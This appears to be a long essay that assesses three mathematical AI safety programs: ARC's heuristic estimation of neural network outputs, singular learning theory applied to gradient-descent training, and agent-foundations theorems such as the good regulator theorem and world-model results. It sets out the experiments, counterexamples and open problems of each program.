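The first wording of the principle had a loophole because the explanation could just contain the answer. Neyman and colleagues now require accuracy on average over many random questions about the same network. They also have a version, the one that matters in practice, in which a program must find the explanation while the network trains, using a similar amount of compute.

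When the target changed, the researchers also moved to simpler systems. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes earlier work on small transformers (the type of network behind language models) and the later shift to networks with random weights.

### Estimating random networks without running them

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies plain layered networks with random weights, up to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers. It estimates each network's average output over normally distributed inputs, and finds the right answers by running each network on about 17 billion inputs.

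Their method tracks cumulants, which are statistics that summarize a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution. The method starts from the known cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, ignoring any above some order K. Raising K replaces more of the presumption of independence with calculation.

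For a network of fixed depth with n neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their method takes time proportional to n/ε² when the neurons apply polynomial functions and ε² is at most about 1/n², so its advantage over sampling grows with the network's width.

The experiments used the more common neurons that replace negative values with 0. At width 256, the best versions had about 1,000 times less error than sampling on networks with 2 hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less on networks with 4. On networks with 8, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

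The method did especially well on rare events. In one test, using as much computation as 5,695 samples, its typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, which that many samples would almost always miss. Wu and colleagues also used the method to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees cover only random weights.

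A simpler version of the method had failed, with errors that did not shrink as the networks got wider. Ignoring higher-order terms is safe only for pairs of different neurons, because their covariance shrinks with width while a neuron's covariance with itself does not. The team found the problem by analyzing the errors mathematically, then corrected for it.

### A contest that sampling was winning

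In mid-2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on these results. Contestants could use any method, but ARC strongly predicted in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best possible algorithms would not sample at all.

The networks in Phase 1 had 256 neurons per layer and 32 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the entries (jamesrahenry, 2026), describes a new sampling-free method that had 77% less error than the cumulant method with K = 3. The new method's error was still about eight times that of sampling at carefully spaced points. One of the better entries used a cumulant-style calculation for the early layers to correct an average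 obtained by sampling, which reduced the error by 18%.

The organizers then made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each, to give cumulant methods a better chance. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes a one-person team's cumulant method that ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard for these networks.

ARC had already said that its methods break down as depth grows, so the Phase 1 result was bad news but not a surprise. It doesn't refute the prediction, which was about the best possible algorithms, but no contest could, since someone might always find a better algorithm later. Changing the networks to suit one kind of method was a sensible way to develop that method, but it made the contest a weaker test.

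### Trained networks

The firmest evidence for the program comes from tiny trained networks. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presented networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's estimate of the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | almost 100% | far cheaper than sampling |
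| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly as good as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that competes with sampling |

In the smallest network, the decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two inputs and the coefficients a₀ and a₁ vary by region. In the regions where the network makes mistakes, a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,000. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

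In the 432-parameter network, the researchers worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do. One, for example, roughly tracks the largest number seen up to the step before last. Most of the others are too densely connected to work out this way. ARC writes that matching sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough", although language models are many millions of times larger.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to start from its methods for random networks and adjust them at each step of training. So far it has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the final layer is trained. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher's personal account, says that the team doesn't fully understand any nontrivial problem about learned structure and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". It also says that an older goal,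 detecting when a network's output looks good for the wrong reason, is mostly on hold because nobody can state it precisely.

### Does the record of number theory support the transfer?

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who came back to lead ARC that year, says the plan depends on two bets, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation and that finding explanations for neural networks is practical. He thinks the first is very likely true, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually understood essentially every surprising result of this kind. He gives the second less than even odds, though the history of mathematics provides some reason for optimism.

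Number theory supports the claim that explanations exist. One standard estimate treats each whole number as equally likely to have an even or an odd number of prime factors, independently of the others. It predicts that the counts of the two kinds up to N differ by little more than √N. This prediction is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis in November 2026 confirmed the prediction, but not the independence assumption behind it. When estimates have failed, as Cramér's did in the intervals that Maier studied, mathematicians have usually found a reason.

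Christiano, Neyman and Xu also sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. This shows how widely the method applies, but not how often it is right, because the problems are unsolved and the three judged their own arguments.

The record is much weaker evidence that a program could find the explanations. Hardy and Littlewood corrected the estimate for twin primes because they already knew that small divisors matter. The flaw that Maier found in Cramér's model went unnoticed for 49 years, even though specialists knew the primes well. Nobody knows the internals of a trained network that well. Even for random networks, people rather than an algorithm worked out which correlations the method could safely ignore.

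Christiano's reply is that mathematicians both discovered and explained their phenomena by hand. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains a network, finds far more complicated behavior, so a similar search might be able to explain that behavior. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* adds that the same kind of objection could have been raised to machine learning. A network has too few parameters to memorize that apples fall, pears fall and so on, and it isn't obvious how training could determine when to replace such facts with a general rule.

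This is a good answer to the claim that only human insight can find explanations, but gradient descent needs a score to improve. A network's score is its error on the training data, and explanations have no equally well-tested score. ARC's main candidate adds up, in bits, how surprising an explanation's own checks are and how surprising the network's accuracy remains afterward. The total for the 10-parameter network was a sensible 40 bits or so, but ARC calculated it by hand. Until a program finds a useful explanation of even a small trained network, the comparison with gradient descent is a hope based on another analogy.

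### The five questions

Number theorists make heuristic estimates through practice rather than from a theorem, so there is no proof to transfer to neural networks. The practice relies on a mathematician noticing which correlations matter. Theory can substitute for this judgment in wide random networks, where it shows that most correlations are small, but nothing yet substitutes for it in trained networks.

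Nobody has a working heuristic estimator, which would generalize both estimates about primes and estimates about networks. A useful limiting case is random networks of fixed depth, where the cumulant method becomes more accurate as width grows. Training is meant to create correlations, which take networks away from this case.

The early tests gave mixed results. The method succeeded on wide, shallow random networks and on rare events, both tests it could have failed. It has done worse than sampling on deep networks, and ARC's researchers have so far failed on the 432-parameter network.

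Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that no fast method can extract more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If so, no fast method can explain every network from its finished weights. ARC therefore plans to record a network's structure as training creates it, which this limit doesn't rule out. Heuristic arguments about the primes didn't face this problem, because nobody had designed the primes to hide their structure.

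The by-products are already useful to people who don't share ARC's goals. They include faster estimates for random networks and a new open problem in complexity theory. Neyman and colleagues also report sampling-free methods for estimating the permanents of random matrices and how often a random logical formula is true.

Christiano estimates about a 10% chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time, but thinks that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. This makes the program more worthwhile than its odds of success suggest, because a clear failure would soon free its researchers for other work. The 432-parameter network is a good place to look for such a failure.

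## Applying a theory of Bayesian learning to networks trained by gradient descent

The Alignment Research Center's best theorems are about networks with random weights. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, is about models that have learned from data, though by Bayes's rule rather than gradient descent. Researchers from Timaeus, many of them now at Resolution, hope to use the theory to find out what a network has learned and to influence what it learns.

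### Watanabe's formula

For Watanabe's Bayesian learner, each hypothesis is a setting of a model's parameters, and the posterior is the weighting of these settings after the learner has seen the data. The learner's free energy Fₙ is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to n observations before seeing them, so a lower free energy means better predictions. In a classical model with d parameters, exactly one setting is right and the error grows quadratically in every direction away from it. Then

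Fₙ ≈ nSₙ + (d/2) ln n.

Here nSₙ is the free energy of a learner that knew the true distribution from the start, and the other term is the additional free energy from having to learn it.

Neural networks don't meet these conditions, because many settings compute the same function. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can have any value. Watanabe proved that for such "singular" models

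Fₙ ≈ nSₙ + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n,

with an error that stays bounded as n grows. The number λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number that matters less.

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how rare nearly perfect settings are. If we pick a setting at random, the chance that its error is at most ε shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε approaches zero. A smaller λ means that nearly perfect settings are more common.

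Take a network with two weights that multiplies its input by a and then by b, and suppose the right output is always 0. Its squared error is proportional to a²b², which is zero whenever a or b is zero, so the perfect settings form two crossing lines. If a and b both lie between −1 and 1, the share of settings with a²b² ≤ ε is

√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

For ε = 0.0001, this share is 5.6%. If the error were a² + b² instead, the settings with error below ε would form a small disk and make up only 0.008%. The disk has λ = 1, half the number of parameters, as in a classical model, while the network has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. With a million observations, the complexity penalty is about 13.8 for the disk and 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3 for the network.

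Watanabe also proved that the learner's expected error on new data from the same source is about λ/n. The formula applies separately to the region around each solution, and each region has its own local learning coefficient. Among solutions that fit equally well, the posterior increasingly favors those with the smallest coefficient. *Patterning* (2026) describes this as a preference for simpler solutions.

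When solutions don't fit equally well, the formula suggests that the learner will switch between them as it sees more data. Suppose one solution has a coefficient 5 lower than another but an average error 0.001 higher. The learner prefers the first solution until 0.001 · n exceeds 5 ln n, at about 54,500 observations, and then switches to the second. The theory uses such switches to explain why learning happens in stages.

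### From the posterior to a trained network

A network in training has only one setting of its weights at a time. Stochastic gradient descent starts from a random setting, repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the error on a small random batch of examples, and stops after a finite number of steps. People transfer the theory to such networks when they go from "the posterior will favor this solution as the data grow" to "training will find this solution as it continues". In the theorem, n counts observations, but in most experiments the number of training steps grows instead, and no general theorem connects the two.

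For the conclusion to survive, all of the following must hold, at least approximately:

- *Gradient descent finds solutions about as often as the posterior favors them.* *Math for AI safety* notes that Khan and Rue derived stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian rule. But networks that could learn a general method for adding numbers modulo p sometimes memorize the answers instead, and a commenter in the debate over the theory thinks this is inexplicable unless the two processes are very different.
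- *There are enough data for the formula to be accurate.* *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that with finite data the error could be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. Even two parameters can cause trouble. If we add a millionth of a² + b² to the error a²b², only a = b = 0 is perfect and λ is 1. But with far fewer than a million observations, the learner can't detect the addition and behaves as if λ were 1/2.
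- *The error is a sufficiently smooth function of the weights, and some setting matches the truth exactly.* Many networks use neurons that replace negative values with 0, which puts kinks in the error, and a language model is unlikely to match the true distribution of text.
- *Solutions with small coefficients behave as people want.* Nothing in the theory implies this. A shortcut that works only on the training data could have a smaller coefficient than the intended behavior.

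The two-weight network shows how the processes can differ. Suppose it must now learn to multiply its input by 1, and its weights start equal, with a product of 0.001. In suitable units of time, gradient descent with very small steps makes the product p grow at the rate 2p(1 − p). The product takes about 3.5 units to reach one half but only 2.2 to rise from 0.1 to 0.9, so the error stays almost flat at first and then drops quickly. Larger linear networks of this kind can go through a series of such drops.

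During the flat period the weights are near a = b = 0, a saddle point where the error falls in some directions and rises in others. The local learning coefficient is defined only at a minimum, so even in this very simple case it is undefined at the points where training pauses between stages. *Math for AI safety* lists finding the right replacement as an open problem, along with whether that replacement rises each time the error drops.

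### Estimating the coefficient during training

Mathematicians know exact learning coefficients for a few kinds of model, including deep linear networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for any polynomial in two variables. For larger networks, researchers estimate the learning coefficient λ with a method that Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced. They take gradient steps from the trained weights, adding random noise and a pull back toward those weights. With the right amount of noise, n times the average increase in error should be about λ ln n.

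Developmental interpretability applies such measurements to copies of a network saved during training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it aims to characterize how abilities develop and to find the stages that precede a given mechanism. Carroll summarizes an early result from a 2024 paper with Jesse Hoogland and others. In small transformers, in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, emerged in distinct stages, which the researchers could find from the geometry of the error without knowing what to look for. *From Global to Local* (2025) cites this and two other studies in which changes in the coefficient coincided with changes in behavior.

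A later version of the method varies only part of a network, such as one attention head. In the interview *38.2* (Filan, 2024), Hoogland discusses how this version led to the discovery of a new circuit (a group of components that work together) in a language model.

These results show that the estimates contain information about what a network is learning. They are weaker evidence for the Bayesian explanation, because many measurements would change when a network's behavior changes. A commenter on Timaeus's launch announcement complained that people often say "phase transition" when they have seen only an S-shaped error curve. The two-weight network has such a curve because gradient descent slows down near a saddle point.

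### An independent test on a larger model

Timaeus wrote in its review of 2024 that it had scaled its methods to billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give reasons for doubt. They studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, predicted closing brackets in strings such as ( [ ] ) at 154 points in its training. By disabling and modifying parts of the model, they identified 26 of its 144 components as a circuit for this task. This gave them an independent answer to compare with the theory's measurements.

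At the end of training, their careful estimate of each component's coefficient ranked the components in roughly the same order as the damage from removing them. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 means identical order, but only 0.16 on natural text with brackets. At the settings they used, the estimate also agreed almost perfectly (0.997) with an ordinary measure of curvature, so it added very little to what a researcher could have learned without singular learning theory.

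Curvature and importance also tended to change together during training, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues compared each component's curvature with the typical importance of all components. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend across the whole model, which is weak evidence of when a particular component takes on its role.

The standard estimator did much worse. With its usual settings, no run stayed in the region where the model's predictions are roughly unchanged. At the smaller of two step sizes, the runs typically moved weights by about three times their normal size. In at least 21 of 24 conditions the estimate was negative, which is impossible for a learning coefficient. When the pull was strong enough to keep the runs nearby, the data had almost no influence.

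This result comes from one model and one artificial task, with runs of only 160 steps, so it doesn't invalidate the results on small transformers. But an estimate from a large model needs its own check before anyone interprets it as a learning coefficient. Oddly, a version of the faulty estimator followed the model's growing ability to track unmatched brackets over training as a whole (0.46), though not from one saved copy to the next (0.02). That version may be measuring something useful other than λ.

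### Changing the data and retraining

The most practical result so far concerns reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. They often give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers than to correct ones. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to remove this bias from Gemma 2 9B by changing how much each of 74,508 training examples counted.

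They sampled many parameter settings near the trained model's and recorded the error on each training example and on a benchmark. In the benchmark's "Hard" questions, the wrong answer is longer or more formatted than the right one. If the error on a training example tends to rise and fall with the error on the Hard questions, giving that example more weight should reduce the Hard error. They combined these covariances into a new weight for each example and retrained the model. They also used the same example weights to train three other models.

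| Model | Accuracy on Hard, before and after | Change on Hard (points) | Change on Easy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.5% → 57.6% | +16.0 | −17.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.4% → 56.6% | +14.2 | −14.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.3% → 57.9% | +13.6 | −16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% → 49.4% | +2.8 | −2.1 |

On "Easy" questions the right answer is the longer or more formatted one, so some loss of accuracy there was expected. The loss was much too large in one category, safety-related requests that a chatbot should answer, where Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of that drop to 2,112 examples in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. When they restored those examples to their normal weight, the drop shrank from 44 points to 13.

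The experiment gives little support to Watanabe's formula, because the calculation doesn't use the learning coefficient. The link between covariances and new weights holds for Bayesian posteriors in general, singular or not. The experiment is better evidence for applying a theory of Bayesian learning to gradient descent, because the calculation predicts how a posterior would respond to different data, and networks retrained by gradient descent moved in the predicted direction.

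But the prediction is valid only for small changes, and these changes were large. The new weights were negative for about 5% of the examples, and the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those examples. They also acknowledge that their samples' relation to the posterior is "not under good theoretical control", and that they used the same benchmark to set the target and to measure success.

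### Does the theory explain generalization?

Large networks can fit random labels, yet they usually do well on new data when the labels are real. Joar Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory doesn't explain why. A small learning coefficient means that many parameter settings compute nearly the same function, but Skalse points out that this function need not be simple in any ordinary sense.

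Skalse's example is a model with 15 parameters that represents polynomials of degree up to 4. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, which is a product of five. Skalse claims that, given one data point, the theory favors a complicated polynomial over the simplest one that fits. The example doesn't quite work, because changing the constant term always changes the output. The parameter settings that fit the point exactly therefore form a smooth surface, and all have the same learning coefficient, 1/2.

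The general point is still right, and a one-parameter model is enough to prove it. Let the model output (1 − w³)x². At w = 1 it outputs 0, and the squared error of nearby settings grows like (w − 1)², so the coefficient is 1/2. At w = 0 it outputs x², and the error grows only like w⁶, so the coefficient is 1/6. The lower coefficient makes x² simpler than 0 by the theory's measure.

Daniel Murfet, who led research at Timaeus, accepted that such models exist. In the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet separated the question of how models with too many parameters can generalize at all from the question of why neural networks do. Murfet thinks the theory nearly answers the first question, but conceded that it gives no deep reason why neural networks generalize and that some writing about it had misled people. The published summary of a talk, *Singular Learning Theory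 and AI Safety*, still contains the stronger claim that the theory "explains why neural networks generalize".

Skalse prefers the explanation that random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, and that training resembles picking at random among the weights that fit the training data. This adds the fact about neural networks that Watanabe's theorems leave out, but it also relies on the unproved assumption that gradient descent behaves like random sampling. Skalse doesn't consider that assumption a serious problem, and agrees with Murfet that Watanabe's theory may help explain sudden changes during training.

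### The five questions

Watanabe's proof adds up contributions from all settings of the weights, and gradient descent never visits most of them. Applying the proof to networks trained this way requires a reason to expect training to reach a region in proportion to its share of the posterior, and that reason is missing. The definition of the local learning coefficient transfers more easily, because it describes the error around a minimum, however the network got there. Sullivan's dictionary similarly contains parallel statements in two subjects that do not always share a proof.

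Gradient descent does match Bayesian learning in a limiting case. With the right noise added, it samples from the posterior if it runs for long enough with small enough steps. Engineers stop training long before that, and the failed runs on Pythia-1B show how hard it is to get near the limit even when researchers try.

Early tests have had mixed results. Researchers have used estimates of the coefficient to identify stages in the training of small transformers, and covariances from a sampled posterior helped remove a bias from a 9-billion-parameter model. But the standard estimator failed on Pythia-1B. Nobody has shown that the coefficient can be used to warn of dangerous changes, and UK AISI's *Learning Theory* agenda lists as an open question whether it can predict changes in a model's honesty.

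There is no known barrier to connecting the posterior with gradient descent. But the one-parameter example rules out a general theorem that a small coefficient implies a simple function, so any such result must use specific facts about neural networks. A broader hypothesis, that a network's internal structure is encoded in the error near its weights, is also unproved. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) studies this hypothesis in simple machines.

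The by-products are good because statisticians can use exact learning coefficients without caring about AI, and engineers can use the reweighting method without believing the theory behind it. But even full success would leave a gap, because Resolution expects the theory to show when and how to intervene in training, but not what behavior to aim for.

This program has an advantage over infra-Bayesianism and logical induction because researchers can test its central analogy on real networks without waiting for a proof. *Math for AI safety* describes a suitable small case, a network with nine hidden neurons that adds numbers modulo 5. One known solution uses sine and cosine waves, as trained networks for this kind of task do, but nobody has determined whether every perfect solution with the smallest coefficient has that form. If someone works this out, researchers could train thousands of copies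 from random starting weights and measure how often gradient descent reaches the solutions where the posterior concentrates.

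## From theorems about ideal agents to real AI systems

After a successful transfer, applying the theorem to a real AI system is still a separate step, and it can fail even when the mathematics is correct. Critch's theorem about bounded FairBots, for example, concerns programs that choose by searching for proofs. Two chatbots negotiating a contract don't choose this way, so applying the theorem to them requires a further argument. The same problem arises for every ideal agent, a mathematically defined reasoner that stands in for a real system and often has unlimited computing power.

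### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo used the name "realism about rationality" for an outlook that he thought lay behind much of agent foundations. Realists about rationality think that reasoning is more like momentum than like biological fitness. Physicists can define momentum exactly and prove things about it. Biologists also need the concept of fitness, roughly an organism's expected number of offspring, but nobody can write a simple equation that gives an animal's fitness in terms of its traits, because fitness depends on the animal's whole body and surroundings. Realists find it natural that there should be one ideal decision theory, or one correct degree of belief for given evidence even when computing power is limited.

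Ngo thought reasoning was more like fitness, mainly because all the intelligence we can observe, in both brains and neural networks, is messy. He later added that we can say one organism is fitter than another, but "perfect fitness" doesn't seem to mean anything. If "perfect rationality" doesn't either, we may learn little about real agents from theorems about perfectly rational ones.

Kosoy replied that a general theory can be much simpler than the things it covers. No simple equation gives the coastline of Africa, but a fairly simple theory could describe which continents are possible on planets. A particular brain is like Africa, and a theory of agents would describe which agents are possible. Kosoy's model for such a theory was complexity theory, which shows engineers what guarantees they can hope for, though it doesn't give them the best algorithm for a problem.

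A commenter objected that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. A method that takes about n^2.8 steps is more complicated, and one that takes about n^2.4 is far more complicated. Kosoy answered that even if the best algorithms for intelligence are endlessly complicated, there could be a simple theory of how performance depends on complexity. This is a fair reply, but we would learn less about any particular AI system from such a theory than we learn about a particular rocket from mechanics.

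Demski thought that rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum and that this hardly mattered, because biologists have a very useful theory of evolution. One exact result in that theory is the Price equation. If offspring inherit a trait unchanged, its average changes in one generation by

covariance of the trait with number of offspring ÷ average number of offspring.

Suppose half the plants in a field are 10 cm tall and leave one seedling each, while the other half are 12 cm tall and leave three. The covariance is 1 and the average number of seedlings is 2, so the average height rises by 0.5 cm, from 11 to 11.5. The equation is exact, but someone first has to count the seedlings, and it doesn't explain why tall plants have more of them. Expected utility theory similarly gives exact answers once someone supplies an agent's beliefs and preferences, which are very hard to infer from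 a neural network.

Another critic worried about how much people can build on a rough theory. Engineers can stack many layers of design on top of logic gates because gates behave almost exactly as described. The theory of evolution explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, but that conclusion is only one step from the theory. The critic thought real AI systems were at least two steps from MIRI's theories, because a theory would first have to change machine learning, which would then have to produce a safe system. One reply was that a theory with known margins of error can still support further layers, as a computer can work when some of its transistors fail. But the margins have to be narrow, and the critic noted that most existing bounds on how well neural networks generalize are too loose to use.

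By 2025 Ngo had changed his mind, writing in a comment on *Agent foundations* that he basically endorsed something very close to the realism he had criticized. This doesn't settle the dispute, but researchers may not need to settle it. A rough theory whose inputs are easy to measure can be more useful than an exact theorem whose inputs nobody can measure. Researchers can learn more by asking, for each theorem, whether anyone can check its assumptions on a real system.

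### The rocket analogy and the missing bridge

In *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue that MIRI published in 2018, MIRI cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the use of unrealistic problems. The dialogue is set in a world with airplanes but no calculus or Newton's laws. Beth works at an institute whose members worry that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon. They are trying to work out how to fire a cannonball so it circles a perfectly round, airless planet forever. Her visitor, Alfonso, complains that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon.

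Beth agrees, but says anyone who could plan a real Moon flight would find the cannonball problem easy, so she finds it alarming that nobody can solve it. She also prefers simple problems because they are precise enough for people to prove one another wrong. When she discusses realistic rockets, designers answer that theirs won't miss.

In our world, the cannonball problem has a short solution. The required speed is √(gR), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the planet's radius. For the Earth, this is about 7.9 kilometers per second. The formula contains nothing specific to cannons and also gives the speed of a satellite in a low orbit, which is why the simplified problem is useful for space travel. People know that the same law governs cannonballs, satellites and the Moon because they have observed all three.

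The analogy therefore supports work on ideal agents only if ideal agents and real AI systems obey the same laws, which critics doubt. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that Newtonian mechanics was useful for reaching the Moon but far from sufficient. Everyone in Yudkowsky's story also knows where the Moon is, whereas people still disagree about what an aligned AI system should do.

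Nate Showell, commenting on *Agent foundations*, compared the field to string theory, arguing that its researchers reason about idealized superintelligent systems and have persistently failed to build a "bridge between idealized models and real-world system". Altair replied that this misdescribes most of the field, and that the goal is a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Altair reported constantly checking whether assumptions match reality, but had no theory ready to test after more than three years of work.

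In that discussion, a critic warned that we hear about pure mathematics that later turned out to be useful, but not about the far larger amount that never did. Another commenter, aysja, replied that most experiments lead nowhere too, and listed successes that began with theoretical reasoning, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity. The critic answered that scientists accepted such theories only after observations had corrected or confirmed them. Neither argument gives a success rate, but the critic's answer shows that Einstein is a poor precedent for a theory that nobody plans to test.

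Altair and the writer Elizabeth Van Nostrand compared agent foundations to chaos theory, which also offers mathematics that is supposed to apply to many kinds of systems, from weather to animal populations. In 2024 they reported that chaos theory had a few successful applications but most of those they examined were overhyped dead ends. Van Nostrand later added, at readers' suggestion, that chaos theory can show engineers when a prediction is not worth attempting. This suggests that impossibility results in agent foundations may be useful in practice before any general theory of agents is.

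### What the good regulator theorem proves

A famous theorem about control shows that a correct proof can be described misleadingly. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that anything that controls a system well and simply must be a model of it. They concluded that a successful brain has to learn by forming models of its environment, and that their theorem founded a "theoretical neurology".

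In the theorem, a system is in some state S, a regulator takes an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. The regulator is good if it minimizes the entropy of Z, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is, and avoids unnecessary randomness.

For example, suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and a thermostat can heat, do nothing or cool. The right action always brings the room to the same comfortable temperature. If the thermostat tosses a coin in cold weather to decide whether to heat, the room will be cold one time in six, and the entropy of the room's temperature is 0.65 bits. If it always heats in cold weather, the entropy is zero.

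The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that in some state the regulator randomizes between actions with different outcomes. If it always chose the action whose outcome is already more common, Z would be more predictable. So the regulator was not as good as possible.
2. Suppose instead that the actions have the same outcome. Randomizing then achieves nothing, and a simpler regulator would always take one of them.
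3. A good regulator therefore takes exactly one action in each state, so R = h(S) for some function h.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that h, the function from the system's state to the regulator's action, can be constant. If a room is so well insulated that the weather has no effect, a thermostat that always does nothing is a good regulator. By Conant and Ashby's definition it is a model of the weather, although it never responds to the weather. A thermostat that reliably holds the room at 350°F is also a good regulator by their definition, because low entropy requires only that the temperature be predictable.

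The proof also assumes that the regulator can see S perfectly, so it never has to infer anything. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on any math paper. He found conditions under which a regulator does need a model. The regulator must receive information at two different times, remember as little as possible in between, and still make the best decision whatever the later information is.

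A forecasting example shows why this works. In the evening, a forecaster studies the weather data and writes a note. In the morning, someone offers a bet on rain, and the forecaster has only the note to go by. If all bets are at even odds, the note needs to record only whether rain is more likely than not. But if the odds could be anything, the note has to give the exact probability, because any two different probabilities lead to different decisions at some odds. In the general theorem, the regulator has to store the complete Bayesian posterior for the state of the system.

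This is a model in the ordinary sense, but the conditions are strict. A trained network doesn't always make the best decision, and nothing forces it to remember as little as possible. Researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, so *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach. It proves that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model. The theorem covers those systems too, but it doesn't show that an agent's parts resemble a model.

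### Recovering a world model from behavior

A later theorem narrowed the gap by replacing assumptions about an agent's design with assumptions about its performance. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, someone who can watch how it pursues them can work out how its environment behaves. They assume that:

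- the environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in
- the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent
- the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes
- the agent's success rate is close to the best possible for every goal in a large family, including goals that require many steps.

Suppose a robot can press a button that turns on a lamp with unknown probability. We tell it to go either left or right and then press the button 100 times. It succeeds if it went left and the lamp came on at most k times, or if it went right and the lamp came on more than k times. If the robot goes right when k is 25 and left when k is 35, it is acting as though the probability is around 30%. We can find where it switches by trying other values of k.

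A good but imperfect robot may choose wrongly when the two options are almost equally likely, which limits the accuracy of this method. If the true probability is 30%, the number of times the lamp comes on in 100 presses typically varies by about 4.6, so the estimate could easily be off by 5 percentage points. With 10,000 presses, the number varies by about 46, or less than half a percentage point. More generally, according to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), if an agent can achieve all goals of depth n, where depth measures how far ahead a goal requires the agent to plan, the error shrinks like 1/√n.

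The range of goals is essential. *How much information does an optimal policy contain* studies what one can learn from an agent that pursues a single reward. Suppose a world has 10 states and 4 actions, and we know nothing in advance about how it works. The best plan for a single reward specifies one of four actions in each state, so it can carry at most 20 bits of information, but a full description of the world needs 360 independent probabilities.

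Richens and colleagues' theorem is much closer to real systems than Conant and Ashby's. It gives a procedure for extracting the model, so "model" has a testable meaning. Researchers can also measure an agent's success rate without knowing how it works inside. If the procedure works on advanced AI systems, it could help people check an agent's plans against what the agent has learned about the world.

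Other researchers have begun to remove the assumptions. The 2026 extension covers less general agents, agents that see only part of their environment, and agents that act partly at random. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* also allows partial observation if the environment can be reset, which lets an experimenter repeatedly put the agent in nearly the same situation.

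The assumption that no mistake is permanent is still a serious limit, as it is for infra-Bayesianism, because safety research is largely about mistakes that people can't undo. Also, nobody has shown that a language model is nearly optimal for every goal in a suitable family. The theorem is about behavior, so an enormous lookup table that produced the same actions as a network would contain the same world model. The theorem therefore doesn't show where in a network the world model is or whether the network uses it to plan.

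### Do language models behave like coherent agents?

Many theorems about ideal agents assume coherence, meaning that a single set of beliefs and preferences explains everything the agent does. Researchers can measure how closely language models meet this assumption, and the result varies with the task.

In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models many times which of two outcomes they preferred. They looked for a utility function, a single score for each outcome, that would predict the answers. It predicted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones. They also counted cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that answered by tossing coins would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%.

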